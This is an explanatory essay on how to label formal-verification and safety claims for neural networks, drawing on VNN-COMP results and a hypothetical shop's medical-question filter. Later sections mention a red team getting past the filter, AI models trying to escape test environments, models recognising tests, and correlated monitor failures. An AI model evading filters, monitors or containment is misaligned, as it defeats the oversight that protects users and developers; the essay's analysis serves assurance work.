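These counts may include both wrong "unsat" answers and "sat" answers without a valid counterexample, because Kaulen and colleagues group incorrect results with missing counterexamples. The 33 errors on SAT ReLU may well be missing counterexamples. SobolBox received credit for none of the 50 true specifications in that benchmark, and a tool that often answered "unsat" would probably have received credit for some.

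On safeNLP, however, the additional errors were clearly "unsat" verdicts. SobolBox first received credit for 795 proofs, of which 382 (48%) became errors under the tolerance. The strict count was already inconsistent, because α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to 647 of the same 1,080 specifications. At least 362 specifications therefore earned points both as proved and as violated.

### Five evidence classes

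A label could avoid this confusion by naming the kind of evidence behind each claim. The five classes below are this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard.

| Evidence class | What it establishes | What could still go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact proof of the implementation | The program has the property for every input in the region | An input outside the region, or hardware that follows different rules | Proofs for 6-bit digit classifiers |
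| Proof about the real-valued model, with a rounding bound | The same, if the program rounds as assumed | A deployment with a different precision or unsupported operations | Murray's robustness certificates |
| Proof about the real-valued model only | The mathematical function has the property | Rounding in the program | Most "unsat" verdicts at VNN-COMP |
| Statistical guarantee | With a stated confidence, failures are rarer than a stated limit | Inputs that don't resemble the sample, or an unlucky sample | NNV's probabilistic method |
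| Search that found no failure | The inputs that were tried passed | Any other input | SobolBox's "unsat" verdicts |

For the same property and region, the first three rows of the table run from stronger to weaker evidence about the deployed program, but the table as a whole is not a ranking. Suppose a bit-exact proof shows that a guard flags every harmful request in a region, but only 2% of harmful requests fall in that region. The proof doesn't cover the other 98%. If the guard also flags all 3,000 harmful requests in a random sample, its miss rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. For a company worried about ordinary users, the test is much better evidence, although its class is lower in the table. The proof is more useful against an attacker, but only inside the region.

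The property stated on the label matters as much as the class of guarantee. When BEAVER labels a prompt "safe", it has proved that at most 10% of responses break the rule. A statistical guarantee that at most 0.1% do would be less certain but would permit far fewer violations.

A limit on a product's failure rate that combines a proof with a coverage estimate is a statistical guarantee, because it depends on a sample of inputs. A randomised-smoothing certificate is also a statistical guarantee, but it depends on a sample of noise. A label for a statistical guarantee should therefore state what the tester sampled at random.

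### The fields of a label

The evidence class is one field among several. The others identify what the evidence is about and let someone else check it.

The label should include a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, because developers often change a model's weights without changing its name. Altering a single bit of the file produces a different fingerprint. The label should also give the version of the software that runs the weights, since the same weights can produce different outputs in different software. In 2025, some tools produced counterexamples whose recorded outputs differed from what the organisers' software computed for the same inputs. The organisers discarded the recorded outputs and ran every network themselves.

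The label should name the component that was verified, because the proof may cover only a simplified or isolated part of the product. At VNN-COMP, for example, a single network stands in for a database index originally built as a tree of networks, and proofs about that network don't carry over to the tree.

**Input region.** A short description can make a region sound much larger than it is. In a VNN-COMP benchmark on real-world changes, α,β-CROWN proved 65 of 72 specifications about classifiers of sheared (slanted) handwritten digits. A second network generates the slanted images, and each proof covers only one original image and a small ball of settings for that generator. The label "robust to shear" would overstate this result, because a digit slanted in another way may fall outside the region.

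Even the edge of a simple region can be ambiguous. A computer can't store 1/255 exactly in binary, so the verifier and the deployed program may round the limit differently. Szász and colleagues note that the inputs a proof covers can therefore depend on the verifier. A label should give the limits as stored numbers, along with a readable description.

The property field should state every threshold and how the developer chose it. The power-grid benchmark's designers adjusted both the size of the input changes and the permitted violation according to whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. That is reasonable for a competition, where problems with easy counterexamples are uninteresting. In a product, however, a tolerance chosen this way reflects what the network can satisfy, which may exceed what the grid can withstand.

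The label should also give a rule for ties. Szász and colleagues point out that a score slightly below zero in the real-valued model may round to exactly zero in the program. If the property requires a score of at least zero, the program then satisfies it even though the real-valued model does not.

The label should state the precision and order of operations that the proof assumes, because the proof can fail in a program that uses different ones. Szász and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who created inputs that fool a network just by changing the order of operations. The label should also state the verifier's precision, since α,β-CROWN can run with either 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

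A label could copy the verifier's exact code version from the competition report, which gives one for most of the tools. Outsiders can't always use the version number to inspect the tool, because some verifiers, such as PyRAT, are closed source. The label should also state whether a separate program checked the proofs and, if so, which one.

The label needs to say how many properties were proved, violated and left undecided. One VNN-COMP benchmark has 150 problems about networks that detect malware. NNV proved 49 of them, found 4 violations and left 97 undecided. α,β-CROWN proved 131 and found violations in the other 19. A developer could report either 33% or 87% "proved" for the same networks. Readers need the undecided count to see that the first figure is low because of the verifier.

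A label that gives counts should also explain how the specifications were chosen. In the benchmark with the 67-million-parameter networks, 17 of the 32 specifications turned out to be false, but its designer acknowledges that his method favours problems with counterexamples. That share is therefore little evidence of how often specifications chosen for other reasons would be false.

For each statistical estimate, the label needs the number of trials, the number of failures, the confidence level, and where and when the inputs were collected. A proof about a guard also needs the guard's false-alarm rate, because a guard that flags every text satisfies "flags all harmful texts" but is useless.

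The label should list the parts of the product and the kinds of input that no evidence covers, and the changes that would invalidate each claim. For example, selling the product to schools instead of companies changes the mix of inputs, so the statistics no longer apply, but the proof remains valid. Retraining the guard would invalidate both the statistics and the proof.

### A filled-in example

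A hypothetical online shop has a customer assistant built on a language model with 8 billion parameters. The shop doesn't want the assistant to answer medical questions. A transformer turns each question into 30 numbers, and a small filter network uses them to classify the question as medical or not. If the filter classifies it as medical, an ordinary program sends a fixed reply and the question never reaches the language model.

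The shop's marketing department might write:

> Medical safety filter formally verified. 720 mathematical proofs.

Both statements could be true. A fuller label for the same product would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter network classifies every point in the region as medical |
| Evidence class | Proof about the real-valued model, with a rounding bound |
| Weights and software | Fingerprints of the filter, the transformer and the language model; versions of the libraries that run them |
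| Verified component | Filter network with one hidden layer and 4,226 parameters |
| Input region | 720 boxes in the space of 30 numbers, drawn around known English medical questions and their rewordings |
| Property | The "medical" score is higher than the "not medical" score; a tie counts as a failure |
| Arithmetic | 32-bit floating point, additions in any order. Rounding changes the gap between the scores by at most 0.0001, and every proof leaves a larger margin |
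| Verifier and proof check | Name, version and settings of the verifier; a separate program checked all 720 proofs |
| Verdicts | 1,000 boxes: 720 proved, 190 violated, 90 undecided |
| Coverage | Of 2,000 medical questions drawn at random from customer traffic in May 2026, 62% were in the region (at least 60%, with 95% confidence) |
| Missed questions | The filter missed 38 of those 2,000, or 1.9% (at most 2.5%, with 95% confidence). All 38 were outside the region |
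| False alarms | The filter diverted 60 of 2,000 non-medical questions, or 3% |
| Search for failures | In 400 attempts, a red team obtained medical advice 31 times, always with questions outside the region |
| Exclusions | The transformer; the language model's answers; languages other than English; images; medical advice given in reply to a non-medical question |
| Changes that end the claims | New filter weights or a new decision rule end all of them. A new transformer ends everything except the proof about the boxes, which may then contain different questions. A new language model ends the red-team result. A new group of customers ends the statistics |

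The proof contributes less here than the word "verified" suggests. The 2.5% limit on missed questions comes from the random sample and would be the same without the proof. The proof adds a guarantee that the filter catches every question whose 30 numbers fall in one of the 720 boxes, even if an attacker wrote it. The red team's results show that attackers can still get past the filter with questions that fall outside the boxes.

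A reader could check every word of the marketing version and still misjudge the product, because it leaves out the 190 boxes with violations and the 38% of medical questions outside the region. It also implies that "medical safety" describes the whole assistant, although the proofs cover about one in two million of its parameters.

### What aviation, the law and AI companies ask for

Aviation has a strong reason to want such information. Collins Aerospace writes in its contribution to the VNN-COMP report that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods before certification authorities will approve them. It cites ForMuLA, a 2023 report on formal methods that it wrote with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Collins says that checking a trained model's correctness and robustness is crucial for showing that the model has no unintended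 functions.

The Collins benchmark for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts already supplies several of the label's fields. Its description gives the types of network, the size of the changes to the sensor readings and three kinds of property. Two of these, robustness and monotonicity, apply only around individual recorded data points. Six tools agreed that 39 of the 62 specifications were true and 23 were false. An engineer seeking approval would also need two facts that competition organizers have no reason to collect: which program will run on the aircraft and how often real sensor readings fall within the proved ranges.

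A law may require a behaviour without specifying how a developer should prove it. The designers of safeNLP cite European legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when a user asks. They themselves recommend that developers provide firm guarantees of this, formal ones if possible. A proof on their benchmark shows only that a classifier recognises certain questions about being a robot, while the legal duty concerns the answer the user receives.

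Companies that build large models have begun to use safety cases, which come from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case goes beyond a label's list of evidence by explaining why that evidence shows the risk is acceptable. In the shop example, the proof would be one premise, and another would have to cover the questions outside the region.

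On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover deployment, inside or outside the company. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that they call for several senior managers to review the safety case before training starts, each with the power to veto the run.

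Some of OpenAI's requirements resemble fields of the label. OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of what agents did, which would let investigators check a claim later. It also wants developers to measure whether models recognise tests, which affects how reliable the test statistics are, and to set limits that block further progress. If a model turns out to be misaligned, its developer should be able to find every later use of it, such as generating training data or grading other models. A label needs the same tracing, because a fault in one component can invalidate claims about products built with it.

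Neither news report mentions a rule that each claim must name its evidence class. They describe requirements about who reviews the argument, who is responsible for it and which safeguards it should include. A manager with a veto could therefore receive a proof, a statistical estimate and a red-team result under the same heading, much as readers of the VNN-COMP results did.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had put safety cases into practice by November. It now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training" and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In one exercise used as evidence, teams of its strongest models try to escape from their isolated test environment. If none escapes, the result counts as a search that found no failure. It may be very informative, since the attackers are capable and persistent, but it does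 not establish an upper limit on how often a future model would escape.

OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so that others can prevent harm if one fails. A label for such a system would need evidence about how often the layers fail together. Two monitors that each miss 1% of dangerous actions would both miss only 0.01% of them if their failures were independent, but 1% if they missed the same actions. Separate evidence for each monitor can't distinguish these cases.

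OpenAI later proposed that companies show they have sufficient safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that the proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced and what role governments would have. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. It published values for its own models, but these come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist also acknowledges that values from different laboratories are hard to compare. A label that identified the weights, software and test data would show outsiders what was missing, even if the company kept the weights secret.

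The industry may develop common rules itself. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. He thinks fully implementing OpenAI's September guidelines would greatly improve current practice but isn't sure it would be enough. A standards body could require evidence classes without first settling the harder question of how much evidence is sufficient.

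### Would anyone read it?

One objection to a fifteen-row label is that most people will see "verified" at the top and stop reading. A long label might also do harm if its length makes a weak claim look thorough, or if it lets a company answer later complaints by pointing to limits listed near the bottom.

The VNN-COMP report suggests that even specialists can put a warning too far from the results it qualifies. SobolBox's description says that its "unsat" results are unsound, but the table of "unsat" results is in a different part of the report. That table ranks SobolBox third, with 1,122, ahead of PyRAT with 1,074, so anyone who reads only the table will conclude that SobolBox proved more than PyRAT.

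This is an argument for moving the main limits to the top rather than for dropping the details. A layered label would begin with two or three sentences for buyers and users. The table would come next, for engineers and auditors, followed by the files that let them repeat the work: specifications, proofs, test records and fingerprints. For the shop's assistant, the first layer could be:

> A filter diverts medical questions before they reach this assistant. In a test on customers' questions, it missed about 2 in 100. Mathematical proofs cover the filter's decision for about 60 in 100, and no proof covers the assistant's answers.

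The first layer needs strict rules because most people will read only that layer. It should identify the verified component, give the share of real inputs that the proof covers, and report the most serious known failure. The text above still doesn't meet the last requirement, since it omits the red team's 31 successes. A company writing its own summary will be tempted to leave out that failure, so an outside auditor or a fixed template should decide what the first layer includes.

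Even with a layered label, a shop that publishes 190 violated boxes may look worse than a competitor that has a weaker filter but publishes only the words "formally verified". Voluntary labels therefore work best where buyers demand them, as an aircraft manufacturer or a hospital might. In a consumer market, honest labels would probably need a rule that applies to every seller.

Software can read the parts of a label that people skip. For example, a company's deployment system could compare the fingerprint of the running weights with the one on the label and mark the claim as expired when they differ. VNN-COMP's results files could similarly use separate words for a proof, a probabilistic guarantee and an unsuccessful search. The scoring program could then count them separately, and readers wouldn't have to search a long report to learn what "unsat" meant.
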